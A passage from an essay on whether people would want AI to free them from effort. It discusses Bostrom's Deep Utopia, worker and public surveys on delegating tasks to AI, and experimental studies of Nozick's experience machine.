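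Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) says this leaves the reader to choose between delusion and oblivion, and that Deborah Vossen looks for an alternative in the experience of being "in the zone". Someone absorbed in a game doesn't worry about whether it matters, although they may start to worry after it ends.

Neither Suits's ending, which is fiction, nor the experience of today's hobbyists shows how many people would feel this way. Someone may enjoy her Saturday football partly because she does useful work during the week. Skepticus, the grasshopper's critical disciple, makes a similar point when he says that people want to be a mixture of grasshopper and ant, which a life of games would not allow.

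### Losing the point of leisure

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an extreme form of provision, a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton's review of the book (2024) explains that it distinguishes two ways for people to become redundant. In *shallow redundancy* they lose their jobs, which Bostrom thinks they could cope with by developing a culture of leisure that encourages hobbies, sports, conversation and the arts. In *deep redundancy* they also lose the point of nearly everything else.

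People wouldn't need to exercise, for example, if tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, or to study if an AI system could put knowledge directly into their brains. Calum Chace, a writer on AI, mentions shopping, gardening and collecting antiques as other activities that would come to feel pointless. According to Arena Magazine, Bostrom's reason is that people do many of the things they consider valuable in themselves largely for the results.

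If Bostrom is right, people would lose interest in many of their apparent pursuits if the results turned up overnight. A gardener who woke to a perfect garden every morning might discover that she had loved the garden rather than the gardening. But another gardener might dig it up and start again, and we can't tell from Bostrom's argument which of them is more typical.

His most disturbing example is parenting. The Independent quotes him as saying that an AI system could be a perfect substitute for a parent, so that people who indulged in "DIY parenting" might slightly harm their children. That depends on what a child wants from a parent. If she only wants patience, good judgement and a well-read bedtime story, the machine might be better. But she may want her father to read the story because he is her father, even if he reads it less well. The same reasoning explains the one task The Independent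 names that AI couldn't do better, a child's drawing for her parents, who want it because she drew it.

Bostrom is still optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* lists his answers in order, from those for people who would be content to feel good to those for people who insist on making a difference.

| What would remain | Example | Does it take effort? | Would anyone else lose out if she didn't do it? |
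|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Bliss from safely altering the brain | No | No |
| Appreciation | Reading great books, drinking tea | A little | No |
| Games and sports | Climbing Everest without help from the machines | Yes | No |
| Purposes that people give each other | Climbing Everest because someone has pledged to be sad unless she does | Yes | Yes, whoever made the pledge |
| Ritual and remembrance | Keeping a religious fast, granting a grandmother's last request | Yes | Arguably |

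The first row would satisfy a hedonist. The second is more modest, but Bostrom points out that some of its pleasures don't run out. Someone who has got all she can from Shakespeare after a few decades might still enjoy a cup of tea on her 200th birthday as much as she did on her 100th. The remaining rows are for people who want something to do, and the last two of these are for people who want what they do to matter to someone else.

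### Can people make up a purpose?

Bostrom uses the term "artificial purpose" for the tasks and challenges that AI could design to keep people engaged. People can care a great deal about invented goals. According to Kirkus Reviews, he observes that more people cheer a soccer goal than the eradication of a disease. But this shows only that invented goals can be exciting, and people may also want to be needed.

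Suppose Joan does the shopping for a neighbour who has broken her leg. The neighbour's need gives Joan a reason to go out even when it's raining, because the neighbour will go without dinner if Joan stays at home. If Joan instead enters a marathon to have something to train for, the training also gets her out in the rain, but she can withdraw whenever she likes without leaving anyone else worse off.

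The pledge in the table is an attempt to fix this by ensuring that somebody really will be miserable if Joan doesn't climb Everest. Astral Codex Ten finds the idea a little gimmicky. It seems so partly because the misery exists only to give Joan something to prevent, and she could help more by talking the other person out of the pledge.

Joan's brother is different if he has spent fifteen years looking forward to reading his sister's novel. He wouldn't be better off without that wish, and a machine-made novel wouldn't satisfy it, because he wants the one she wrote. The same is true of the grandmother's last request and the father's bedtime story. Only one person can fulfil each of these wishes, and nobody invented them to keep that person busy.

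Someone who adopts a purpose just to have one can therefore gain a challenge and a reason to get up, but the purpose doesn't make her useful. To be useful, she needs other people who want something from her in particular. People can deliberately create that situation. A couple might have a child partly because they want someone to look after, and the child's wishes would be just as real as if the pregnancy had been an accident.

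People could also set up zones where the machines won't rescue anyone, so that a climber depends on her own skill. Astral Codex Ten picks out this suggestion, which Bostrom makes almost in passing. But if she falls into a crevasse and begs for help, either the machines save her, which means she was never in much danger, or they let her die for a purpose she no longer wants.

Some philosophers would say that none of this is enough for a meaningful life. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, as Hammerton describes it, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people couldn't do if all their efforts were redundant. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things around them. Hammerton finds this plausible, but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against rival theories or say how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. Hedonists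 can ignore the second complaint, because they don't count something as a loss if nobody feels it, but anyone else who wants to recommend deep utopia has to answer it.

There are also things that no machine could give to everyone. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog about the book, gives the example of coming first in a contest, and Bostrom accepts this limit. These are Keynes's relative needs, and they would give people something to strive for without anybody having to invent a pledge. But one person can satisfy them only if another goes without. A literary prize with only one winner would still give Joan a reason to write a better novel than her rivals, though nobody would need the novel any more than before.

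## The view that AI should take the chores and leave the pursuits, and the surveys behind it

On the third view, people want relief from some tasks, as in the second view, so that they can put their own effort into others, as in the first. Joan would hand over the tax return and the weekday cooking and have more time to write her novel. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, someone in Germany complained that AI should be cleaning the windows and emptying the dishwasher to leave time for painting and poetry, but that so far it's the other way round. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, is more hopeful. In Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggests that AI agents could relieve workers of tedious tasks without displacing them.

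The view combines two claims. The first, which most of the surveys address, is that people want to hand over their chores and keep their pursuits. The second is that handing over the chores will give them more time and energy for the pursuits. Whether it does depends on who gets the time AI saves.

### Self-determination theory

The view gets some support from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing in the 1970s. The theory holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (feeling in control of their decisions), competence (feeling capable and effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). According to *Predicting Technology Acceptance*, a preprint about AI assistants, research has shown that satisfying these needs fosters motivation, engagement and wellbeing at work and in education.

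Someone else can satisfy Joan's hunger by bringing her dinner. It is harder to give her a feeling of competence, because people usually get that by trying something and finding that they can do it. If an AI system writes the novel, Joan gets a book but doesn't find out whether she could have written it. Other people can give her more autonomy by removing obstacles, for example with a guaranteed income that would let her leave a boss she disliked, but she still has to make the decisions. Relatedness depends on other people, and she may feel it as much from looking after someone as from being looked after.

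So the theory gives Joan a reason to treat the offers differently. She does the tax return to avoid a fine, and it teaches her nothing, so she loses little by giving it up. She chose the novel herself, and it tests what she can do. An accountant who enjoys difficult tax returns might have the opposite reasons.

The theory is better evidence about what is good for people than about what they want, since people can neglect their needs. It also concerns how people feel about their lives. If Joan played a game rigged so that she always narrowly won, she might feel very competent, and the experience machine could presumably satisfy all three needs. The theory therefore supports the claim that people need to be active, but not the claim that their activity has to be useful or even real.

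In "Psychological Needs and AI Delegation Across Four Social Domains" (*Telematics and Informatics*), Magnus Liebherr, Ala Yankouskaya and colleagues compared people's willingness to let AI take on certain roles with how far they felt their needs were satisfied. They analysed answers that 35,018 internet users in 35 countries gave in a 2023 survey (Dolan, 2026, *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion*). The respondents rated their autonomy, competence and relatedness, and said whether they would let an AI system teach their child, diagnose an illness, advise them on a minor mental health problem or act as a daily companion.

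People who felt more competent were more willing to accept an AI doctor or teacher, and people who felt more autonomous were more willing to accept an AI adviser or companion. Relatedness predicted little across the whole sample. The result for doctors is weak evidence against the third view, even though one might expect capable people to be the keenest to do things for themselves. Few people diagnose their own illnesses, so an AI doctor would replace the doctor's effort rather than the patient's, and the question mostly tests whether people trust the machine. An AI teacher comes closer to replacing a parent's own effort, though most parents already leave much of their children's teaching to a school.

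*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026), a related analysis of 30,994 people in 35 countries, found that people were most willing to give AI the role of companion. That would be surprising if only other people can satisfy the need for relatedness. However, Liebherr and colleagues describe the companion in their study as one that supports people in day-to-day tasks. If respondents in both studies read a similar description, many may have been thinking of an assistant rather than a friend.

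The answers varied a lot by region. In sub-Saharan Africa 62.5% would use the companion, compared with 32.9% in the Nordic countries. The researchers couldn't establish that the questions measured the same thing in every culture, and the scenarios were hypothetical. Still, gaps this large are a reason not to assume that the other surveys, most of which polled Americans, reflect views elsewhere.

### Which tasks workers would hand over

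The most detailed evidence about chores comes from a Stanford survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks. They recruited them through LinkedIn and two online platforms between January and May 2025. The workers first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they worried about losing their jobs. Then they rated, from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely"), how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely.

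The average answer was above 3, which the researchers count as a positive attitude, for 46.1% of the tasks. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more and 6.2% averaged 2 or less, which leaves about 87% in between. A middling average could mean that everyone wants a moderate amount of help, or that half the workers hate the task and the other half love it, as one might expect with cooking.

Workers were less keen to automate the tasks they enjoyed, as the third view predicts, but the correlation was only −0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. They were also less keen where they worried more about job loss, and that correlation was nearly as strong (−0.22). When workers rated their desire for automation at 3 or more, their most common reason was that it would free up time for high-value work (69%). They also wanted to avoid repetition (47%), improve quality (47%) and escape stressful tasks (25.5%). The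 first reason suggests that they want to put their effort elsewhere, though high-value work isn't necessarily work they enjoy.

In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average above 3. One worker in that sector wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but added "No content creation". This is the survey's clearest sign that people want to keep a pursuit for themselves, although artists also depend on their work for income.

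Much of the resistance had little to do with enjoyment. When participants described how they might use AI at work, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23% feared that it would replace them, and 16% thought it lacked human qualities. Workers who keep a task because they don't trust AI may hand it over once AI improves, and it has improved a lot since early 2025.

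Shao and colleagues also had workers rate tasks on a five-level Human Agency Scale. At level 1 the AI agent does the task alone, at level 3 it is an equal partner, and at level 5 it can't function without continuous human involvement. Level 3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only group who mostly chose level 5. On 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level than AI experts thought necessary. The researchers interpret this as a preference for more human agency, but workers were asked how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively. Those who chose a high level may simply think that the AI would do the task badly alone.

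In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) found that workers more strongly wanted AI to do tasks they considered pointless. The 202 US workers gave 620 ratings of 171 tasks, based on how far they agreed with statements such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely the scores were spread), the wish to have AI do it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording vital signs.

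This fits the third view, but a chore doesn't have to be pointless. Joan has a good reason to file her tax return. And if she thought a weekly report was pointless, she might want nobody to write it, rather than a machine. Ghia and colleagues point out that a task can feel pointless and still matter to the organisation. The nurse's record of vital signs may be how the next shift finds out that a patient is getting worse.

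A broader survey found more resistance. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling firm YouGov to question 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, including people who don't use AI. Respondents rated how well AI could do 14 kinds of workplace task and said how much AI involvement they would want in their own jobs. For most of the tasks, a majority wanted no AI involvement. Respondents were more willing to involve AI in tasks they thought it did well, but even for those where they rated it most capable, such as research and data analysis, nearly half wanted none.

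This is a problem for the third view, because research and data analysis include plenty of drudgery. The wording may explain part of the difference from Stanford's results, since Stanford told workers to suppose that AI could do the task completely. Concern about jobs probably matters too. People can dislike a task and still want to be paid to do it, and 64% of the people in Anthropic's survey were worried that AI would cause job losses.

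### Which tasks AI can do

The German complained that AI had taken the wrong tasks. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present evidence that this could happen at work more generally. They used the same 202 workers' ratings of how meaningful the same 171 tasks were. They then had GPT-4o, a language model, play workers in many more occupations, which gave them ratings for 10,131 tasks.

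One study compared 3,179 computer tasks likely to be exposed to AI, judging by patents, with 2,349 less likely to be. The exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. The less exposed ones scored higher on emotional awareness, meeting people in person, building relationships and social connection. If this is right, AI will be better able to take over tasks in which workers feel autonomous than those in which they feel connected to other people.

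The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The main comparison relies on a model's estimates of how workers feel. When the researchers repeated it using only the human ratings, they found the other six differences again but not the one for creativity. They also counted differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. "Exposed" means only that AI could plausibly do the task or speed it up substantially. An art director may still prefer to sketch her own layouts even if her software can do it.

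### What Claude users hope for

Anthropic's interviews also cover life outside work. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. It asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude then put each person's answer into one main category.

| Main hope | Share | What AI would do | What the person would do |
|---|---|---|---|
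| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Routine work | Harder or more valuable work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Coach and support them | Change habits, improve their health |
| Life management | 13.5% | Organise schedules and paperwork | Whatever they now have the attention for |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Work and chores | See family, take up hobbies, travel, rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Help bring in money | Build a business, or live on passive income |
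| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Help with problems such as disease and poverty | Often nothing in particular |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | The work of a larger team | Run a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Teach them | Study |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Help carry out an idea | Have the idea, and do some of the making |

Professional excellence, life management and time freedom are closest to the third view, and together they account for 43.4% of the answers. The answers about learning also fit this view, because those people want help with a pursuit. Some answers are closer to the second view, such as that of an entrepreneur in Honduras who imagined relaxing while AI did the work and built up the wealth.

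Some people first talked about productivity but gave a different answer when the interviewer asked what they wanted it for. An office worker in Colombia had used the time saved on work to cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Joan, by contrast, would save time on cooking and use it to write. A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less brain power on clients' problems and more time reading.

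The 5.6% in the creative expression category are people whose main hope was for AI to help them make things such as games, films and books. The low share doesn't show that the others want to keep creative work for themselves. Someone who wanted AI to do the laundry so that she could paint would probably come under time freedom, but someone with no interest in art would also be outside the creative category.

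The interviewer also asked about worries, and people could mention several. Unreliability came up in 26.7% of interviews, jobs and the economy in 22.3%, autonomy and agency in 21.9%, the loss of mental skills in 16.3%, and meaning and creativity in 11.7%. The autonomy category includes AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and people having to use AI against their wishes, so the 21.9% doesn't measure how many people want to do more for themselves.

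These figures come from people who used one company's product and agreed to an interview about it, so they leave out people who want nothing to do with AI. The interviewer asked for hopes before worries, which may have encouraged positive answers, and Anthropic used the model it sells to ask the questions and classify the answers. The interviews are more useful for showing the range of things users want than for estimating how many people in general want each of them.

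### What the public expects

In polls, the general public is more pessimistic. Rainie and Anderson published a survey in September 2026 in which 1,505 US adults had to choose between two statements about AI. 64% chose the statement that it will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning "by replacing human beings in most tasks", and 36% chose the statement that it will let us find greater purpose and meaning "by freeing human beings from most routine tasks".

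One of these statements is about most tasks and the other is only about routine ones, so Joan could agree with both, but she had to pick one in the poll. The poll was also about what people expect AI to do, rather than what they want it to do. Someone who would love to hand over her chores might choose the gloomy statement because she expects to lose her pursuits as well.

Ipsos (2026) found a similar split in June, when it asked 1,533 people about AI in US workplaces. Only 30% expected AI to improve workers' experience by freeing up time from repetitive tasks and helping with more challenging ones, while 67% expected it to make their experience worse by eliminating jobs and increasing the pressure to be productive. The optimistic option is close to the third view. Many people therefore seem to doubt that employers will use AI that way, whatever they themselves would like.

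People who already use AI report mostly good effects on themselves. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 52% of users said it had improved their motivation to learn new skills and 5% said it had worsened it. For creativity, the figures were 45% and 8%. But 51% also felt they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time. These are users' impressions, so they don't show whether the users' work improved.

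Elon University's next poll, in October, was about jobs. In it, 65% of US adults agreed that people would lose purpose and dignity if AI took some of the meaning out of their work (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, 2026). The statement was conditional, so people could agree without expecting AI to make work less meaningful, although 62% did expect most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling. Among workers, 70% said that paid work was extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 81% said the same about their role in their family.

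That 70% complicates the third view, which sorts tasks one at a time. Joan might happily give up any single part of the payroll. If she gave up all of it, she would also lose her colleagues' reliance on her to pay them on time, and her place as someone who supports a household. So she could want to hand over each of her chores at work without wanting to hand over all of them. (Surveys about quitting work for a guaranteed income ask about this more directly.)

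### Drawing the line between chores and pursuits

The third view is easiest to apply when a person knows which of her tasks are chores. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that software should let workers switch AI on or off for each stage of a task, and mark the parts they want to do themselves. Joan could then use AI on Tuesdays and cook on Sundays, and her brother could leave it switched off, without anyone having to decide whether cooking is a chore for everyone.

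This doesn't help if Joan misjudges what she would miss. She might hand over the research for her novel because reading forty years of local newspapers sounds tedious, then discover that her best ideas used to come from stories she wasn't looking for. Beginners have a similar problem. A new payroll clerk learns what a normal payslip looks like by checking hundreds of them, and if an AI system does the checking, she may never become good enough to enjoy the difficult cases.

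People are also glad to do some tasks themselves even though they don't enjoy them. If Joan shops for a neighbour with a broken leg, the trip counts as a chore, because she wouldn't go if the food turned up by itself. But it makes her useful to someone, and she might miss that if an AI agent ordered the groceries. She has to weigh this against what the neighbour wants, and the neighbour may prefer a delivery to feeling like a burden.

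Some voters look for a sense of purpose in work that includes chores. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters. Nearly 1,000 of them wrote about what people should do to earn a living and feel they have a purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. The main themes included care and human connection, and skilled trades. Both involve many necessary tasks that few people would do for fun, such as changing sheets or clearing drains.

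Care work also provides one of the best examples of AI successfully taking the chores and leaving the pursuits. A US healthcare worker told Anthropic that AI had relieved the pressure of documentation, which left the worker with more patience for nurses and more time to explain things to patients' families. This only works if the worker can spend the saved time with families, and a hospital could instead have used it to assign the worker more patients.

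### Who decides what to hand over

According to Ranjit and colleagues, managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to expose to AI, often under pressure to improve efficiency. They have no particular reason to start with the tasks that workers dislike. Suppose the most interesting part of Joan's job is working out why the payroll figures don't add up, and it also takes most of her working time. Her employer would save the most by automating that part and leaving her to approve the results.

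The October poll gives some idea of how much pressure workers feel to use language models. Among those who use them on the job, 30% called their employer's expectations an extremely or very important reason for doing so, and 30% said the same about feeling that they had to keep up. A larger share, 46%, said the same about doing their job better. The poll doesn't show what they would have chosen without the pressure, and people's choices can differ from their survey answers.

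Even without a manager, self-employed people can lose the time AI saves them because they have to keep up with rivals. In Anthropic's interviews, half the respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit of AI, while 18% said the savings were illusory, nearly all of them from experience. A freelance software engineer in France said the ratio of work to rest hadn't changed, because everyone has to run faster just to stay in place. This resembles the collective action problem Danaher describes among employees. Each freelancer can gain by using AI to take on more work, but if they all do it, clients come to expect the faster pace and none of the freelancers gets more free time.

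The same thing could happen to Joan if she tried to live on her writing. She would be competing with people who publish hundreds of AI-assisted books a year, and she might have to let AI draft chapters that she would rather write herself. A guaranteed income would let her ignore those competitors. So provision may allow people who want to make a living from a pursuit to keep doing it themselves. If Joan stays in payroll and writes before breakfast, she won't have to let AI write any of the novel, although her competitors may leave her with fewer readers.

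## Do people refuse the experience machine because it is not real?

Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine, but he never surveyed anyone. Since about 2010, researchers have put versions of the choice to students, online survey workers and philosophers. Most people refuse his original offer. It is harder to tell whether they refuse because the experiences would be unreal, since there are many other things to dislike in the story.

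### The reasons people give

For *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), the philosopher Dan Weijers gave questionnaires to first-year students in two philosophy classes and two marketing classes in August 2012. Each student read one of seven stories, chose between the machine and reality, and explained the choice. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 story, 66 (84%) chose reality. The philosophy and marketing students didn't differ significantly.

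According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of the students who refused showed *imaginative resistance*, meaning they rejected something the story asks them to accept. For example, some people worry that the machine will break down, although the story assumes that it works. Another 9% said it would be depressing to come out every two years, which is a fair complaint about the 1974 version but not the 1989 one. Weijers attributed another 10% to overactive imagination, because they found the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia describes it as unfair to count "unnatural" as a mistake, because Nozick himself gave the machine's artificiality as a reason for refusing it.

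About 22 students were imaginative resisters. Even if all of them would have plugged in once they accepted the thought experiment's rules, 44 of the 79 students (56%) would still have refused. Some of the resisters might have refused anyway. Weijers warns that the reasons people write down may not be their real ones. A student who feels that something is wrong with the machine, but can't say what, might write that it could malfunction.

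Löhr (2018) tested whether philosophers follow the story's rules better than people without philosophical training by giving both groups several versions of it. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople misimagined the story in one of these ways. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. One philosopher refused, saying "I cannot ignore my husband and son", even though Nozick stipulates that nobody needs to stay out of the machine to look after others.

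That answer is a mistake if the question is what would be best for the philosopher, who should then set the family's interests aside. But if the question is what people want, wanting to be with one's actual husband and son is a good answer. It is also a reason connected to reality, since the machine could only supply imitations of them.

### Preferring the life one already has

Status quo bias could explain many of the refusals even if nobody cared about reality. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that people chose an option more often when the question described it as their present arrangement. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), Weijers describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey. They could then freely swap it for the other. Because the gifts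 were assigned at random, about half the students would have swapped if only their tastes had mattered, but only about 10% did.

Weijers traces the bias to people valuing a gain only about half as much as avoiding a loss of the same size. If Joan entered the machine, she would lose the life she has and gain one she knows little about. She might refuse even if she thought the new life was somewhat better.

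She could also refuse out of caution, since swapping a familiar life for an unknown one is risky. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, lists risk aversion separately from status quo bias as a possible influence on these decisions. In Nozick's story, the machine works perfectly, but people may still doubt it, as Weijers's students did.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) proposed the *reversal test* to detect status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad for people to live longer. The test is to ask her whether it would be good for people to live shorter lives. If she says that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present length of life is about right, and she should be able to explain why. If she can't, she probably prefers it because it is the present one.

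According to EA Forum's *Reversal test*, Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each suggested asking people whether they would disconnect from the experience machine if they were already connected. They guessed that most people would refuse both to enter and to leave. People who care about contact with reality have a reason to leave, but those who are merely attached to their present arrangement have a reason to stay.

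Felipe De Brigard (2010) gave 72 American undergraduates a story, which *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) quotes. A man in sunglasses rings the reader's doorbell on a Saturday morning. He tells her that she was connected to an experience machine by mistake, and that all her experiences so far have come from a computer program designed to please her, including the unpleasant ones, which were there to prepare for greater pleasures. She can go back to her real life, or stay and forget the conversation.

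De Brigard divided the students into three groups of 24. He told the first group nothing about their real lives, and 54% chose to leave the machine. He told the second that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 50% chose to leave. He told the third that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and only 13%, or three students, chose to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 13% without mentioning the prison, which makes it seem that hardly anyone would leave an experience machine for reality.

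In a second study, De Brigard told some students that their life outside was "not at all like" the one they had experienced so far. This time 59% chose to stay. He concludes that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have been experiencing, whether real or virtual.

The Monaco result is good evidence for some such reluctance. If students cared only about reality and pleasure, most of them should have left for a life that offered both. However, a result of 50% in a group of 24 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The choices of the students who heard nothing about their real lives are also hard to explain by status quo bias alone. More than half of them chose to give up a familiar life, designed to be pleasant, for an unknown one whose only stated attraction was that it was real.

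De Brigard's story makes the machine the status quo, so it doesn't remove status quo bias. Weijers tried to remove it by asking students to choose for a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life on an experience machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened on the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and either way he will forget the choice and believe he is in reality. Weijers told the students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends and say what would be best for Boris. Of the 77 who read this story, 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% of those who read Nozick's.

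The two stories differ in several ways, and Weijers also tested versions in between. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), he estimates what each change contributed to a total difference of 40 percentage points:

- Removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story contributed 16 points.
- Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself contributed 12 points.
- Giving the stranger a past that was half real and half simulated contributed 12 points.

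The last of these estimates is shaky. In the first run, in 2011, 60% of 124 students chose the machine when Boris had the divided past, compared with 48% of 93 when he didn't. In 2012 that difference seems to have almost disappeared.

Weijers included the stranger because people are likely to be more rational about a life that isn't theirs. But they may also overlook things that matter. The students know nothing about Boris except how much he has enjoyed himself, and where. If Joan were choosing for herself, she would think of her brother and of fifteen years of notes on the ferry strike. She could tell Boris to take the machine and refuse it herself without being irrational, because she wants to write a particular novel and Boris has no such plan, as far as anyone knows.

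### Losing friends and family

Basil Smith (2011) criticised De Brigard's experiments because the groups were small and De Brigard said too little about the procedure. He added that all the participants were students, and that nobody filling in a questionnaire can feel what they would feel if they really faced the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a calm answer on paper may be more rational than one given in front of a real machine, and that a few students are enough to challenge what philosophers had assumed about everyone. Both replies help philosophers who want to know whether hedonism is true, but they don't help much in finding out what people want, where it matters who answered and whether they would have chosen differently in practice.

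Smith's most important objection is that a person who leaves the machine in De Brigard's story loses everyone she knows. If the doorbell rang at Joan's house, she would learn that her brother was part of a program. She could value reality a great deal and still not want to start again among strangers. Someone who refuses both to enter the machine and to leave it may therefore pass the reversal test, because either move would separate her from the people she loves, even if some of them turn out not to be real.

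Smith tested his version on a more varied group of people in two countries. He emphasised that those who left the machine would have to start their lives over, and 71% chose to stay. That is higher than the 59% in De Brigard's second study, and Weijers thinks this emphasis may explain most of the difference. The comparison also suggests that De Brigard's students weren't very unusual.

Weijers then tested the importance of relationships directly. He recruited Americans with at least a high-school education through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to imagine being offered a permanent place on an experience machine in 2062. The machine would give them much more enjoyable and varied experiences, without illness or disability, including time with "enhanced versions" of their favourite people. He asked what would be best for them, leaving aside the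 effects on others. Of the 140 people who read this version, 42% said they should accept. A second version added that all their friends and family had already moved to their own machines and would no longer be in contact with anyone outside. Of the 101 people who read it, 68% said they should accept.

The share who wanted to stay in reality fell from 58% to 32% when everyone they loved had accepted the offer to leave it. Some of the fall may be because people took their loved ones' acceptance as a sign that the offer was good. But the result fits Smith's objection well. Many people seem to want to stay in reality because of the other people in it, though 32% wanted to stay even without their loved ones.

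Weijers also found that, in the first version, people were more likely to accept if they were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed more often in the past week. People who said they led a purposeful and meaningful life seemed more likely to refuse, but that result just missed statistical significance. He calls this analysis "fishing" because he tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some would have looked important by chance.

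De Brigard's 2025 chapter compares the experience machine with online virtual worlds such as Second Life, where he says users find meaning and fulfilment. These users show that people can care about what happens in a place that isn't physical. But in Second Life they also meet real people, make their own decisions and build things themselves. An experience machine would take all of that away, so someone could find Second Life fulfilling and still refuse to plug in.

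### Two lives that feel the same

Some philosophers avoid the problem of switching lives by asking people to compare two whole lives that feel exactly the same. In Roger Crisp's version (2006), one person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, and is brave and loving. A second person has the same experiences from birth to death, but on an experience machine. Neither person switches lives, so a preference for the status quo shouldn't affect the comparison. Eden Lin (2016) uses a similar pair of lives to argue against hedonism. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people living them, so if the first is better, hedonism is false.

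Rowland (2017) tested this comparison in an experiment in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. He gave 81 Mechanical Turk participants a new version of the story about Boris, in which half of his most enjoyable experiences have come from the machine and half from reality. His future life will be equally long and happy whichever he chooses. This time 73 of the 81 (90%) said that Boris should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

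Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this severely undermines the study. Rowland can partly answer this objection, because he asked everyone to explain their choice. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference, while most said that reality mattered in itself. He adds that people with no preference should have ticked the two boxes about equally often. Only eight people ticked the machine, so not many can have had no preference.

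This second argument fails if people break ties in favour of reality. Suppose Joan is 99% sure that only experiences matter. If the two lives feel the same, she loses nothing by choosing the real one, and there is a 1% chance that she gains something. So she should always choose it, even though she is almost a hedonist. We therefore can't infer how much people value reality from a choice in which they give up nothing to get it. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call this the *freebie problem*.

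They recommend making people choose between more pleasure and more reality, as Nozick did. In their proposed test, one person spends his whole life on a machine and has very good experiences, while another spends his in reality and has slightly good ones. People would rate each life from 1 to 10, so they could give both the same score without having to say they had no opinion.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) object to the comparison of identical lives for a different reason. A real novelist or scientist gives other people novels or discoveries, while someone on the machine gives them nothing. People may prefer the real life because it does more good for others, even if it is no better for the person living it. If so, the comparison is poor evidence against hedonism about wellbeing, but it suggests that people want to be useful.

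Together, the two stories about Boris suggest something between hedonism and Nozick's view. When the lives were equally happy, 90% of people chose reality for him, but when the machine offered a far more enjoyable life, only 45% did. Rowland's explanation is that many people value both pleasure and reality, and will give up reality for enough pleasure. This also fits De Brigard's results, in which 87% of his students stayed on the machine when the alternative was prison, but only 50% did when it was a luxurious life in Monaco. The studies used different participants, so the exact size of the change isn't reliable.

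### Pills and permanent bliss

People may refuse because they dislike the machine itself, whatever they think about reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared it with less invasive ways of improving someone's life. They found that 29% of participants would accept the machine, 53% would take an experience pill, and 89% would take a pill that improved their overall functioning.

The experience pill changes more than the method of delivery. Someone who takes it feels much better but still sees the world as it is, meets real people and does whatever she would have done. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the choice is between pleasant feelings and feelings that suit the situation. The increase from 29% to 53% therefore doesn't measure how many people were simply afraid of the machine, because some of the extra people may have accepted the pill because they could keep their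 real lives.

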